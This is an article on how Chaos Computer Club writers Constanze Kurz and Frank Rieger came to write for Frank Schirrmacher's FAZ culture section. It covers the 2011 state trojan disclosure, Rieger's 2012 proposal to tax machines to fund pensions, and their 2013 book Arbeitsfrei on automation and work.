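# Frank Schirrmacher, the Chaos Computer Club writers and the FAZ debate on automation and work

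## How Chaos Computer Club writers came to the FAZ, from 2009

The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) is a centre-right German national daily published in Frankfurt since 1949. From 2009 its culture section became one of the places where educated Germans argued about computers and their effects on society. Frank Schirrmacher, the co-publisher in charge of that section, gave regular space to Constanze Kurz and Frank Rieger, two spokespeople of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Europe's largest association of hackers. At first they wrote mostly about surveillance and data protection, and later about work. In May 2012 Rieger argued in the FAZ that when machines replace workers, taxes on the machines should replace the workers' taxes and pay for pensions. In October 2013 he and Kurz published *Arbeitsfrei*, a book about their visits to automated workplaces.

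The culture pages of the FAZ, a conservative newspaper, were an unusual place for hackers to start an argument about taxes and pensions. They did so there mostly because of Frank Schirrmacher.

### The publisher and his method

German newspapers call their culture section the Feuilleton. It carries reviews of books, plays and concerts, and in bigger papers also long essays and disputes about politics and ideas. A small group of publishers (five in Schirrmacher's day) runs the FAZ jointly, without a single editor-in-chief. Each looks after particular sections, so the Feuilleton can sound quite different from the business pages.

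Schirrmacher, born in 1959, rose quickly, becoming an editor in the Feuilleton in 1985, its head in 1989 and a publisher of the whole paper in 1994. These dates come from Albrecht von Lucke's *Von Habermas zu Schirrmacher* (2014), an essay in the political monthly Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik that compares him with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, mostly in Habermas's favour. Even so, von Lucke credits Schirrmacher with bringing the internet, genetics and nanotechnology into the Feuilleton almost single-handedly, against colleagues who wanted to keep to theatre, music and literature. Eleven editors left in two waves in the quarrel over his direction for the section.

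Schirrmacher usually picked a theme early, opened with a provocation, and kept the debate going long after another editor would have moved on. In 2000 he began a series on the natural sciences by mocking the European intellectual as still fumbling with a new word processor. On 27 June of that year the Feuilleton filled page after page with letters of the human genome, which the biochemist Craig Venter had just deciphered. In 2004 he published a book on the ageing of society, and the FAZ covered the subject for months. Jens Jessen, one of the editors who had left, later wrote that where there was no subject to debate, Schirrmacher created one by holding the debate.

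Schirrmacher gave outsiders an unusual amount of room in these campaigns. Seibt, Augstein and Kreye (2014), in *Man of the Future*, their obituary for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, compared the space and steady presence he gave favoured authors to what is normally found only in academic journals. They also described how he pursued people. When he met the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter at a Munich conference in January 2010, he hardly left his side for two days, and the Feuilleton then drew on Gelernter's ideas for years.

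By then his subject was the computer. His book *Payback* (2009) was about losing control of one's own attention, and *Ego* (2013) was about an economy run on algorithms and self-interest. The newspaper covered the same subject. In April 2010, for instance, Schirrmacher (2010) presented a dialogue in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* between the American internet theorist Clay Shirky and the sceptic Evgeny Morozov on whether the internet frees people or helps regimes to control them. The paper also ran special series on digital thinking. But he lacked German authors who could explain, as insiders, how the machines worked.

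### The club and its two authors

The CCC began with a meeting of its founders in West Berlin in September 1981. It is a registered association with about 7,700 members and local chapters across the German-speaking countries. The club uses "hackers" to mean people who take technical systems apart to find out what they actually do. They often publish their findings, which embarrasses the people who built or bought the systems. The club campaigns for freedom of information and open government, and German journalists and parliamentarians have long consulted it for technical expertise.

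Kurz was born in East Berlin in 1974. Her father was an engineer, and the secret police took an interest in the family because some of her relatives worked for the church, according to DW's *Talking Germany* (2015), a television portrait. She began studying economics, which seemed a sensible choice after reunification, then switched to computer science and wrote her doctoral dissertation on voting machines. According to London Speaker Bureau's *Dr. Constanze Kurz*, an agency biography, she advised the Federal Constitutional Court as a technical expert in the case against data retention (the blanket storage of everyone's connection records). From 2010 to 2013 she also sat on the Bundestag's commission on the internet and digital society as an expert for the Left party's parliamentary group. She was advising the Left in parliament while she wrote for the FAZ.

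Rieger, born in 1971, had co-founded companies in mobile navigation, information security and electronic reading. *Frank Rieger*, a biography from the Berlin media art festival transmediale, lists him as chief technology officer of a firm that sells secure communication systems. He wrote for the FAZ and for the cultural quarterly Lettre International. The first book he and Kurz wrote together, *Die Datenfresser* ("The Data Eaters", 2011), was about how companies and the state collect personal data.

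### From the "nerds" to a regular column

The Chaos Computer Club writers' path to the FAZ began a few days before the federal election of September 2009, when Schirrmacher published "Die Revolution der Piraten" in the paper's Sunday edition, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung (FAS). The article was a long portrait of the Pirate Party, a new party that campaigned against data retention and internet blocking. Its real subject was the party's typical member, the nerd. Schirrmacher described nerds with some affection, as boys who take radios apart at the age of four and later change the combination on their briefcase every day. The book chapter *Demokratie ist (auch) Software* (Grünenberg, 2011), whose author gave the whole book to the Pirates for free, quotes the article at length.

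He argued that these people had already begun to program the future of society, since software was coming to shape every part of life. He wrote that a different form of intelligence was entering German politics, and he left open whether that would turn out well. Grünenberg reads him as saying that nerds could serve as translators, because most people will never understand the new environment from the inside and society has to talk to those who do. That view would have given him a reason to hire a few of them, and within months hackers were appearing in the paper.

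In January 2010 the Feuilleton printed Rieger's "Der Mensch wird zum Datensatz" ("The human being becomes a data record"). Rieger wanted lawmakers to act against the mass profiling of people's lives, and he hoped the Constitutional Court would bar the authorities from building such profiles from retained data. The article was well timed, because in the same weeks the governing coalition was setting up the Bundestag commission on which Kurz would sit, and on 23 January Schirrmacher published an editorial calling for more digital intelligence in Germany.

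Kurz's column "Aus dem Maschinenraum" ("From the engine room") also started that year. London Speaker Bureau says it ran fortnightly from 2010 to 2019, which would make well over two hundred instalments if she kept to that schedule. She wrote about security holes and monopolies in new technology, and about democratic alternatives to them. A fixed column is a bigger commitment than a guest essay. Editors bring in guests when they need them for a debate, whereas Kurz could choose a subject that nobody else at the paper was excited about that week.

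The evidence suggests but does not prove that Schirrmacher recruited Kurz and Rieger in person. Seibt and colleagues name Kurz, along with Gelernter, Morozov and the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier, among the kindred spirits whom he recognised early and then backed fully. They do not list Rieger. But a German blogger, in a post from about February 2010, called Schirrmacher the driving force behind the FAZ's turn to digital subjects and cited Rieger's article as an example. The post appears in translation, under a December date, in *The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (2010) on Edge, the website of the New York literary agent John Brockman, a friend of Schirrmacher's. Seibt and colleagues and the blogger, who watched Schirrmacher from different sides, thus agree that he wanted such authors and made room for them. Neither account includes a story like the one about Gelernter in Munich,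 and Kurz or Rieger may just as well have contacted him first.

The same blogger had jokingly called the FAZ the "central organ" of the nerds. He welcomed the new subjects because he thought German public debate had a lot of catching up to do, and he rejected the suspicion that Schirrmacher was only advertising *Payback* as superficial. But he thought the FAZ's role as the nerds' paper was fragile. Other parts of the paper still showed arrogance towards online culture, and nobody at the FAZ had made clear who these nerds were supposed to be. He also recalled the genome pages of 2000 and wondered whether a spread in binary code might come next.

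### The state trojan edition, October 2011

About twenty months later, on 9 October 2011, the FAS devoted its entire Feuilleton to police spyware that the CCC had analysed, and printed many pages of the code.

The legal background is needed to see why this was a scandal. In February 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court had limited how the state may spy on computers. Sauerbrey (2011), in *Digitales Troja*, sets out the distinction the judges drew. A full search of someone's computer by means of secretly installed software was permissible only where life, limb, liberty or the state itself was in danger. A weaker measure had a lower threshold. Investigators could listen in on internet calls by tapping them on the suspect's own machine before encryption, and German officials call this "source telecommunication surveillance". It came with three conditions:

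- a judge had to approve each function of the software;
- technical means had to confine it to communication in progress;
- it must not open the computer to third parties.

Investigators had assured the public that their software stayed within these limits. The CCC obtained copies and reverse-engineered them, working out from the machine code what the program did. In its statement of 8 October, the Chaos Computer Club (2011) reported that the trojan could download any further program from the internet and run it. With such additions it could switch on the microphone or camera, or carry out the full computer search that the court had almost entirely forbidden. Even without them it could take screenshots of whatever was in the browser, including notes and unsent emails.

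The trojan was also very badly made. Commands to the infected computer were unencrypted, and the program did not check who had sent them. The club proved this by controlling the trojan with software it had written itself. A moderately skilled stranger could have done the same, planted false evidence on a suspect's disk, or sent false data to the police. Officials had promised in 2008 to tailor the software by hand to each case, but the several versions that reached the club all used the same built-in key. The data passed through a rented server in the United States.

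In its statement, the club said it had received the software through anonymous submissions. Sauerbrey reports that a defence lawyer in a case before the regional court in Landshut, Bavaria, had passed on a client's hard disk with the trojan on it. Both accounts can be true, since the club had several copies and good reason to protect its sources. Before publishing, the club informed the interior ministry so that investigators could trigger the trojan's self-destruct function without compromising ongoing cases.

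The authorship of the edition is only partly clear. The code and technical findings were the club's, but Schirrmacher seems to have written the accompanying essay. The historian of technology George Dyson praised it as "Schirrmacher's piece" in a comment that appears in Brockman's *Code Is Law*, an introduction to the English version of the edition. The style also fits Schirrmacher. While the club wrote about missing authentication, the essay told readers that the trojan could read their thoughts, because taking a screenshot every second as someone composes a text records the thinking itself.

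Schirrmacher was dramatizing, but his essay made a real legal point. A half-written email is not communication in progress, so investigators tapping a conversation have no right to it. The Landshut court had already ruled against such screenshots, and Sauerbrey considers them plainly unconstitutional. Schirrmacher had put the hackers' finding into a sentence that made people care about it even if they did not care about encryption keys.

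Bavaria soon turned out to have used such software at least 22 times, and several other states had also used trojans. The federal government admitted that customs, the federal police, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the domestic intelligence service all used some kind of spyware. The Bundestag held a special debate, to which the interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, sent a deputy. Friedrich had attacked the club for its disclosure, and Schirrmacher responded with an FAZ commentary against him, headlined "Außer Kontrolle" ("Out of control"). In a poll for the broadcaster ZDF that month, 52 per cent opposed secret online searches and 43 per cent supported them.

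Within weeks of the disclosure, Sauerbrey wrote that the federal and state governments were blaming each other, as were the two coalition parties. Lawyers had been urging a proper statute for this kind of surveillance since 2008, but there was still none. The club had gone further and asked the state to end all secret infiltration of computers, which it did not do.

### What each side got out of it

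The FAZ gained, first of all, a scoop that its own staff could not have produced. *German State Malware Cracked and Exposed*, a post on the Canadian law blog Slaw, called the partnership unlikely for a right-of-centre newspaper. Von Lucke sees a longer-term strategy. The internet was becoming a rival to the Feuilleton as the place for national debate, and Schirrmacher responded by bringing the internet's subjects and people into the paper, so on this reading the hackers were helping to defend print.

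The FAZ gave the club readers it would never have reached through its own channels, including the conservative politicians who were writing the surveillance laws. That same October Peter Altmaier, the chief whip of the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag, described his discovery of Twitter in the paper as a new life among pirates. Some in the club were uneasy about so much attention. A 2010 issue of the club's magazine, *die datenschleuder*, opens with the question of whether the club had now sunk into the establishment, among lobbyists' canapés and embraced by politicians of every party.

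Schirrmacher and the CCC also shared some concerns, which were more conservative than one might expect of hackers. Von Lucke describes Schirrmacher's lasting fear as the loss of the autonomous bourgeois self, the person who decides what to think and what to keep private. The CCC argued against the trojan on the grounds that the constitution protects a core of private life (diaries, conversations in the bedroom), and that people now keep that core on their laptops. FAZ readers could follow this argument even if they disliked the Pirate Party.

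Critics on the left were less impressed. *Bei der Linken abgeguckt* (Sundermeier, 2012), an article in the Berlin weekly Jungle World, described Schirrmacher as an editor who depended on scoops and for whom criticism of capitalism was the latest one. In August 2011 Schirrmacher had written in the FAZ that he was beginning to believe the left was right; nine years earlier he had still put his hopes in the free play of market forces. Sundermeier's sharper criticism was that the Feuilleton often just printed opposing views one after another, so that all readers could find their own opinion confirmed, while the politics, finance and business sections carried on as before. This limits a debate about taxing machines, because the economists and managers who would have had to respond were reading those other sections.

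In the section's favour, Sundermeier does cite an interview with Dietmar Dath, a socialist who worked there. Dath said that a conservative colleague editing one of his articles had objected that he was not consistent enough in one place, because the colleague wanted it to be a good left-wing text. A section willing to help a writer with opposing politics could also work with hackers.

Von Lucke is the harshest critic. He accuses Schirrmacher of campaign journalism: repeating the same alarm for months, publishing advance extracts from his books in Bild and Der Spiegel, and being careless about the difference between truth and invention. His main example is the book on ageing, which predicted a great shock between 2010 and 2020 and which von Lucke, in 2014, found quite unhinged. Seibt and colleagues describe much the same behaviour but admire it. They consider Schirrmacher's persistence unique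 and say it brought into the open matters that others had hidden behind technical jargon. Their praise carries some weight because Gustav Seibt was one of the eleven editors who had walked out on Schirrmacher.

The newspaper's coverage of the state trojan fits both descriptions. It was a campaign, with a whole section cleared for the story and a follow-up against the minister. But the CCC had published the program files with its analysis, so anyone with the skill could check whether the trojan did what the newspaper claimed. Readers could not check a forecast about the mood of an ageing country in fifteen years that way. Von Lucke's charge therefore applies most to Schirrmacher's forecasts, and less to articles for which Kurz and Rieger had first examined the technology. Their later writing on work falls in between, because others can check their account of a factory visit but must wait to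 see whether a forecast about jobs was right.

### After June 2014

Schirrmacher died of a heart attack in Frankfurt on 12 June 2014, aged 54. Von Lucke wondered at the time who could take over his role at a paper that, like most dailies, was in serious financial trouble. In 2018 Jakob Augstein, the publisher of the left-leaning weekly Der Freitag, dedicated a symposium on digital debate to Schirrmacher. In *Schirrmacher's Heritage*, Kreye (2018) saw the symposium as an attempt to carry on Schirrmacher's programme, and added that surprisingly few intellectuals were addressing how science and technology change society.

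Kurz's column continued for about five years after Schirrmacher's death, so by then it can hardly have depended on his favour alone. From the start of 2015 she was also on the staff of netzpolitik.org, a Berlin news site for digital rights. Sources differ on when the column ended. Elevate's *Constanze Kurz*, a biography for the 2020 edition of an Austrian festival, describes her as still writing it, while London Speaker Bureau gives 2019 as its last year. The agency's text is more reliable because it is later (it mentions an honour she received in 2021) and gives both a first and a last year, whereas festivals tend to reprint whatever biography they have on file. Transmediale's 2018 description of Rieger as a regular FAZ author may also be out of date, since the latest book it mentions is *Arbeitsfrei*.

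## Frank Rieger's case that robots must pay for pensions, May 2012

On 18 May 2012, seven months after the trojan edition, the FAZ published Rieger's essay "Roboter müssen unsere Rente sichern" ("Robots must secure our pensions"). He proposed taxing machines in place of the workers they replaced and giving everyone a share of the proceeds, which he called the automation dividend.

KHM's *Hacking, On- and Offline Surveillance, Robots, the Future. Chaos Computer Club*, a post from the Academy of Media Arts Cologne, introduces the essay as a manifesto and gives its opening lines in English: "Soon everything will be different. Machines will be better than humans, anywhere." The almanac *Glanzlichter der Wissenschaft 2012* by Böhm, Bosse and colleagues carried a piece by Rieger called "Bald wird alles anders sein" ("Soon everything will be different"), almost certainly the same text. Its subtitle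 also uses the word "manifesto", in this case for "socialising" the automation dividend. "Socialising" is a strong word for an essay from a conservative newspaper, since German socialists had long used it for taking companies into public ownership. Rieger's proposal would have let owners keep their machines but taxed the work the machines did.

Basic income was already in the news that spring. Liebermann (2012), in a paper for a Munich congress on the subject, describes how the Pirate Party's success had revived the German debate. Television news reported that the party favoured a basic income, talk shows invited its members, and the media came to treat the idea as if it belonged to the Pirates. Rieger gave FAZ readers a different reason to consider a basic income, starting from their pensions.

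### The argument step by step

Six days after publication Yannick Vanderborght summarised the essay in English for BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, an international association devoted to the idea. In his summary the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Robots and algorithms are replacing people in the labour market, and a revolution is on its way.
2. The state and the pension system live largely off paid work.
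3. If machines do the work and the tax rules stay as they are, the money runs out, and society breaks down along with the public finances.
4. The state should therefore move step by step towards an indirect tax on non-human work.
5. The proceeds should pay for pensions and for a basic income, as an automation dividend for all.

Vanderborght doesn't say that the state depends on paid work for its revenue, but the argument requires this premise. If the state got its revenue from land or oil, it could still pay pensions after losing every worker. He also writes that the current tax philosophy has already "caused" the collapse. Rieger more likely meant the collapse as a warning, because he went on to say that people could still control the consequences of the upheaval.

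The words "gradually" and "indirect" make the proposal milder than its headline. A business pays an indirect tax, such as value-added tax, to the tax office and passes it on in its prices. Rieger may have meant this kind of tax, or only one that isn't charged on each robot. Either would avoid the need to count algorithms, which he also wanted to cover and which can't be counted the way robot arms can.

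### How wages pay for German pensions

Germany's public pension insurance is pay-as-you-go, meaning that today's workers pay for today's pensioners instead of building up personal funds. According to Sozialpolitik aktuell, a German social-policy information site, each year's contributions and tax subsidies must cover that year's pensions. If they fall short and the reserves cannot make up the difference, the contribution rate has to rise.

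The pension contribution rate was 19.6 per cent of gross pay from 1 January 2012, split equally between employee and employer, according to the Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung, the federal office that oversees social insurance. The contribution on a monthly wage of 3,000 euros was thus 588 euros. According to Deutsche Rentenversicherung, the public pension insurer, the employer withholds the employee's half from the wage, adds its own and sends both to the worker's health insurer, which forwards the money.

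Both halves of the contribution disappear if a company replaces the employee with a machine. The Federal Employment Agency may pay contributions for a while, as it does for people on unemployment insurance benefit. But Sozialpolitik aktuell notes that by 2012 nobody paid pension contributions for recipients of the basic benefit, on which the long-term unemployed depend. If a machine replaced a worker for good, the pension system would therefore eventually receive no contributions for that worker. Raising the rate for everyone else would make matters worse, because employers pay half of the increase for each employee and nothing for a machine.

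The Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung's *Entwicklung der Beitragseinnahmen der allgemeinen Rentenversicherung im Jahr 2012* puts 2012 contributions to the general pension scheme at about 192.9 billion euros. Compulsory contributions on ordinary employment made up 174.4 billion of this, while the employment agency paid only 3.3 billion.

The pension system did not look in trouble, though. Contributions had grown by almost four billion euros since 2011 even though the rate had come down from 19.9 per cent, so total wages subject to contributions must have grown by more than three per cent. The trade union federation DGB (2012) put the pension reserve at about 25 billion euros at the end of July, or roughly an eighth of a year's contributions. The government wanted to cut the rate to 19.0 per cent, which the unions called irresponsible because they wanted to keep the money for later. In January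 2013 the rate fell to 18.9 per cent. Whatever machines were doing to individual jobs, they were not yet draining the pension insurance when Rieger wrote, and his argument concerned the future.

Rieger's argument also differed from the pension debate that Germans were used to. Schirrmacher's campaign on ageing had been about a country with too few young people to support the old. The unions and the government were arguing about how to divide that burden between pensioners and contributors, and whether to cap contributions at 22 per cent. Rieger's concern applied even to a country with plenty of young people, if they could not find paid work. He also proposed adding a new payer, rather than dividing the burden differently among the existing ones.

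Fourteen years after Rieger's essay, the German financial company MLP complained in its August opinion piece *Eine Rentenreform ohne den Faktor KI ist nicht zu Ende gedacht* (2026) that pension financing still depended strictly on wages and that reformers were leaving artificial intelligence out of their plans.

### An illustration with one company

The following example of the mechanism uses illustrative numbers that do not come from Rieger. Suppose a company employs 100 people at 40,000 euros a year each, then automates and keeps 20 of them at the same pay, while its value added stays at 10 million euros. Value added is a company's sales revenue minus what it buys from other companies. According to Kontrast, a left-leaning Austrian news site, it comes from both labour and capital, which includes machines, vehicles and buildings.

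| | With 100 workers | With 20 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | 10,000,000 euros | 10,000,000 euros |
| Wages | 4,000,000 euros | 800,000 euros |
| Pension contributions at 19.6 per cent | 784,000 euros | 156,800 euros |

The company produces as much as before, but the pension insurance gets 627,200 euros less. Recovering that from the wages of the remaining 20 workers would require raising the contribution rate to 98 per cent. A levy of about 6.3 per cent on the company's value added would bring in the same amount.

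The company has saved 3.2 million euros in wages and another 313,600 euros in employer's contributions, about 3.5 million in all. After the levy, it keeps almost 2.9 million of that to pay for the machines. Automation still pays off if the machines cost less than this, but some that would have been worth buying without the levy no longer are.

If the levy applied to every company, a competitor that kept all 100 workers would owe the 6.3 per cent on top of its full 784,000 euros in contributions. It would then pay more than it does now, even though it had replaced nobody. Lawmakers could avoid this by lowering the wage contribution as they phase the levy in. If they replaced the wage contribution completely, a levy of 7.84 per cent would collect 784,000 euros from either company, however many people worked there. Rieger's call for a gradual redesign is compatible with such a switch, but also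 with other designs.

The calculation assumes that the 80 people find no other work. If they all found new jobs at the same pay, their new employers would pay the missing 627,200 euros into the pension insurance, and there would be no gap. The case for the levy therefore depends on machines reducing paid work across the whole economy, which economists dispute and which cannot be determined from one company's accounts.

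### Why Rieger wanted more automation

Rieger hoped that taxing machines would speed up automation, whereas people who propose such taxes often want to slow it down. According to Vanderborght, he argued that if the tax system turned more automation into more real wealth for everyone, social peace would last and the country would gain a competitive advantage "of historical dimensions". Presumably, he reasoned that workers resist machines that take away their income, but would have much less reason to do so if their pensions and a basic income depended on what machines produce. Companies could then automate sooner than their rivals abroad, and nobody would need to fear losing a job. He added that such a society would have to invest heavily in technical and social research.

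Kurz and Rieger (2013) give the historical side of this argument in the introduction to *Arbeitsfrei*, the book they wrote a year later. They recall that countries which adopted a technology first, as England did with the steam engine and the automatic loom, kept an economic lead that sometimes lasted decades. Early adoption often brought injustice and protest, and the "dividends of automation" went mostly to a few. They see the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, as really fighting economic conditions.

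This history supports only part of the claim. It suggests that automating early gives a country a lead and that unfairness causes unrest. But England gained its lead despite the unrest and without sharing the proceeds, so its example gives no reason to think that sharing them puts a country ahead. A tax on machine work also makes machines more expensive, as the example of the company shows. A country would therefore come out ahead only if reduced resistance sped up automation more than the tax slowed it down, and Rieger did not work out whether it would.

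The word "dividend" belongs to an older tradition. *Digitale Dividende* (Kind and Ehrenberg-Silies 2016), a short profile for the Bundestag's technology assessment office, traces basic income back to Thomas Paine. It defines basic income as an income sufficient to live on that goes to every citizen regardless of origin or performance. In 1795 Paine wanted to compensate people who had not been born with land, and later writers took up the idea as a "social" or "national" dividend. Rieger argued similarly that because a few people own the machines, everyone else should get something in return.

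Rieger connected basic income with digitalisation in a national newspaper four years before Kind and Ehrenberg-Silies called the connection new. Their own history also mentions the American Robert Theobald, who proposed a basic income in the 1960s to offset the effects of automation. Rieger mainly added the German pension system, which gave the idea a specific expense to cover. His term later appeared in academic writing, for instance in the title of Florian Butollo's 2018 article *Automatisierungsdividende und gesellschaftliche Teilhabe*, and people continue to make the same demand. In August 2026 Maurice Höfgen, a columnist for the Berlin daily taz, asked why the state does not tax the productivity gains of machines so that everyone profits from progress.

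Rieger did not think that money would be enough. For most people a job also brings self-confidence and gives the day a structure, and many who lose all regular and meaningful activity become bored and depressed. He saw plenty for them to do in social services, art and culture, and reviving towns and landscapes, though the market pays poorly for such work. Critics of an earlier basic income plan, as Kind and Ehrenberg-Silies report, had already objected that it would decommission people and fob them off with cash, and a Social Democratic party commission had concluded in 2008 that money alone was not enough. Rieger shared this concern but still wanted the basic income. It remains unclear who would organise the useful work, or whether anyone would pay people extra for doing it.

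### What the essay left open

Vanderborght's summary names neither a tax base nor a rate. Companies do not record "non-human work" in their books, so a tax office would need a substitute such as profits, value added or the stock of machinery, and each would fall on different companies. Value added, for instance, includes what the remaining 20 employees in the example produce, so a levy on it would tax human work too. It is also unclear where automation begins, since combine harvesters were replacing farmhands and spreadsheets were replacing clerks long before 2012.

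The transition has no timetable either. Moving too early would burden companies whose machines have not yet replaced anyone, but a long delay would leave the pension insurance short of money in the meantime. The Bundestag could, however, have passed the proceeds of a machine tax on to pensioners without first rebuilding the contribution system, because federal subsidies already supplied about a quarter of the pension insurance's income in 2014.

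It would be harder to decide who gets which pension. In Germany a pension depends on what a person earned and paid in. According to Deutsche Rentenversicherung's *Wie hoch ist Ihr Beitragssatz?*, a higher income brings a higher pension, up to a ceiling on the earnings that count. A robot's contributions would earn nobody a claim, so someone who lost a job to a machine at 40 would get a small pension even if the fund were full, unless the law credited the missing years or paid everyone the same amount.

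A basic income would pay everyone the same, but it would cost far more than filling a gap in the pension fund. The Berlin project Mein Grundeinkommen pays 1,000 euros a month to people chosen by lot. Paying that to 80 million residents would cost 960 billion euros a year, about five times what the pension insurance collected in contributions in 2012. The state could save part of this by dropping other benefits, perhaps including some pensions, but Rieger promised in his headline to secure pensions.

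## The book "Arbeitsfrei", October 2013

In his FAZ essay, Rieger largely assumed that machines were replacing people. In October 2013 he and Kurz published *Arbeitsfrei* to show readers where and how this was happening. The book came out with Riemann, a Munich publisher in the Random House group. The title is a pun, since Germans call a day off "arbeitsfrei" but the word literally means "free of work". The subtitle translates as "A voyage of discovery to the machines that replace us".

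### Following a loaf of bread

Kurz and Rieger went to workplaces and explained the machines they found there. They compare their approach to that of a doctor, who examines the patient first, and that of a hacker, who analyses a technical system before making it do something new. The CCC had treated the state trojan in the same way. To concentrate on how things work, Kurz and Rieger left out most of the ethics of industrial farming and the food scandals, which they thought could fill many volumes.

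The nine chapters of part one follow bread from a farm and a much larger "agricultural factory" to the plant that builds combine harvesters, then to the mill, the makers of milling machines and the bakery. Because bread also needs packaging, fuel and transport, the last three chapters of this part cover a printing works, an oil refinery, and the warehouses and lorries that move the goods. The longest chapter in the book, at almost thirty pages, traces milling from the grindstone to the fully automatic mill. Part two has five chapters on the future: driverless cars, drones and remote presence, robots that build robots, "friendly machines on the horizon", and the automation of mental work.

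The picture credits hint at which chapters of "Arbeitsfrei" rest on firsthand observation. Rieger took the opening photographs for the first eight chapters, from the farm to the refinery, and for the chapters on drones and on robots building robots. The chapters on friendly machines and mental work open with stock photographs. The credits don't prove who visited what, but stock photographs fit the subject of those two chapters, since machines that don't exist yet can't be photographed.

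Kurz and Rieger chose bread because they thought farming had already gone through changes that other industries still faced. In the early nineteenth century a farmer with a steel plough and a horse could feed a handful of people, and today a farmer feeds hundreds. A hundred and fifty years ago more than half of all adults in Germany, and quite a few children, worked on farms, in mills and in bakeries. Less than five per cent now work in agriculture, although Germany is still an important producer worldwide.

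The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the older one includes millers and bakers and the newer one covers only farming, but the direction of the change is not in doubt.

"Arbeitsfrei" predicts changes on this scale in very many occupations, only much faster and more radical. The history of farming supports the scale of that forecast better than its speed. A fall from 50 to 5 per cent over 150 years averages three percentage points per decade. At that pace, much of the change can happen between generations, as farmers' children take factory jobs. The same fall within twenty years would average more than 22 points per decade, and most of the people affected would lose their occupation in the middle of their working lives. Farming therefore shows that a huge sector can shed nearly all its workers, and that a country can find other work for them if it has enough time.

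### Speed, power and the cotton gin

According to the introduction, how hard a new technology hits a society depends on the speed of the change and the number of people it affects, directly or indirectly. For Kurz and Rieger, who gains from the change depends instead on how power is distributed.

They illustrate this with the Luddites. Within a few years, mechanical looms and spinning machines made experienced English weavers and spinners practically superfluous, because unskilled people could run the machines after brief instruction. In the same period, new laws turned common land, on which landless people had grown their food, into private property. The laws were intended partly to give fewer owners larger fields, where they could use the new farm machines more efficiently. The laws therefore left people who lost their living to a machine with less to fall back on, which on this reading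 is why the machines were so ruinous.

This puts the two hackers close to the old labour movement. Kern (2023) recalls in *Weberaufstand der Kulturwissenschaft* that the movement's Christian, communist and social democratic wings all equated technical progress with human progress. Kern was reviewing a book by the media scholar Gavin Mueller, who rejects that equation and has considerable sympathy for sabotage. Kurz and Rieger want the machines, but they also want workers to get better terms than the weavers did.

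The most interesting example in the introduction is the cotton gin of 1793, a fairly simple machine that combs the seeds out of harvested cotton with fine wire hooks. Before the gin, an enslaved worker needed a ten-hour day to clean a single pound. The machine raised this output by up to 25 times and made cotton, which had not been very profitable, enormously lucrative. Planters opened up vast new fields and the number of slaves multiplied, although, as Kurz and Rieger say, one might have expected planters to need fewer workers. Slavery also spread to states that had hardly known it, and some historians call the gin a major cause of the American Civil War. In Britain, mills turned the cotton into cheap cloth, and the poor no longer had to patch every garment until it fell apart.

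Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that growing and picking a pound of cotton takes half a day and cleaning it takes a full day, for a total of 1.5 days. The gin cuts the cleaning to a twenty-fifth of a day, and the total falls to 0.54 days. If planters sell the same amount as before, they need almost two thirds less labour. If they sell about 2.8 times as much, they need as many workers as before, and if they sell ten times as much, they need 3.6 times as many. The gin replaced people who cleaned cotton, and planters then needed far more people to grow and pick it.

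This is awkward for a book about "the machines that replace us", but "Arbeitsfrei" acknowledges that new technologies have repeatedly created new markets and with them a need for workers, though usually less dramatically than here. Bread production lost jobs instead, because people don't eat ten times as much bread when it gets cheaper, and because machines have taken over nearly every step between ploughing and baking, leaving no large manual step to absorb the displaced workers.

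Forecasting what will happen in another occupation therefore requires knowing whether it is more like bread or more like cotton. If software makes legal advice very cheap, for instance, people might ask for so much more of it that lawyers stay busy, or they might not. The introduction describes both cases but gives no way to tell in advance which one applies. Kurz and Rieger instead use the gin to show that the existing balance of power determines what follows from a boom, and on this they are clearly right. The gin created an enormous amount of work, and the people who did it had no say and no share in the profits.

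### Baxter, the robot that looked sad

Older industrial robots mostly could not see, feel, hear or find their own way around, so factories had to arrange the workplace to suit them. Kurz and Rieger thought better sensors, faster image processing and more computing power were about to end this. Robots could then move into places built for people, where they would be both colleagues and competitors.

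On 13 October 2013 the authors presented one such machine in the taz, a left-wing paper with rather different readers from the FAZ's. Their article, "Der Automat schaut traurig" ("The machine looks sad"), was about Baxter, a robot from the American company Rethink Robotics. A worker teaches Baxter a task by demonstrating it, and its face shows people nearby when something has gone wrong.

Baxter's face is an animated screen whose expression depends on the robot's status. According to the University of Sheffield's *Baxter Robot*, sensors on the head also detect people close by, and Baxter stops if it drops a tool it needs, whereas some other robots carry on without it. An ordinary personal computer in its chest runs all this. Basic Thinking's *Baxter der lernende Industrieroboter der nicht programmiert werden muss* (2014), a German blog post, puts Baxter among the "co-bots", or collaborative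 robots, which manufacturers hoped to fit into an existing workforce. Until then industrial robots had mostly been large, expensive and specialised.

Teaching by demonstration matters for jobs because programming is part of the cost of a robot. If a specialist has to write a new program for every product, a robot pays off mainly in long runs of identical parts, and people keep the work on small batches. A robot that anyone on the line can retrain between batches would threaten those jobs too.

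Baxter's skills were modest. Scientific American's *Need a Hug?* describes the robot's MIT debut, where it spent the morning in a lobby putting miniature boxes of sweets and small candles into a pumpkin-shaped bucket. Rethink Robotics closed in 2018. Other manufacturers sell collaborative robots today, but those who expected in 2013 that Baxter would soon be a colleague were too early.

In *„Intelligente“ Roboter und die Humanisierung von Arbeit*, Lamberth examines the belief that intelligent robots will work alongside people instead of replacing them, and criticises it as a kind of salvation story. Supporters of this belief promise that robots will ease the shortage of skilled workers, take over unpleasant tasks and perhaps even shorten working hours. This criticism applies only partly to Kurz and Rieger, since they called the machines both "colleagues" and competitors in the same sentence.

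### Minding the machine or doing better work

The introduction describes two ways automation can turn out for the people who still have jobs. In the bad one, they feed machines, work at the machines' pace and do whatever a machine cannot yet do cheaply. Kurz and Rieger think this feels much as it did in the Luddites' day. Skilled workers become mere operators, and their knowledge gradually disappears because nobody needs it. Often a company reorganises all of its production to suit the machines instead of replacing one person with one machine, and the old skill no longer has a place.

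They illustrate the good outcome with a remark attributed to the Polish writer Stanisław Lem that machines should do any work they can, so that people are free for more interesting and creative things. They say this is already happening in many places where social conditions are right. More demanding and responsible jobs could then replace monotonous and dangerous ones.

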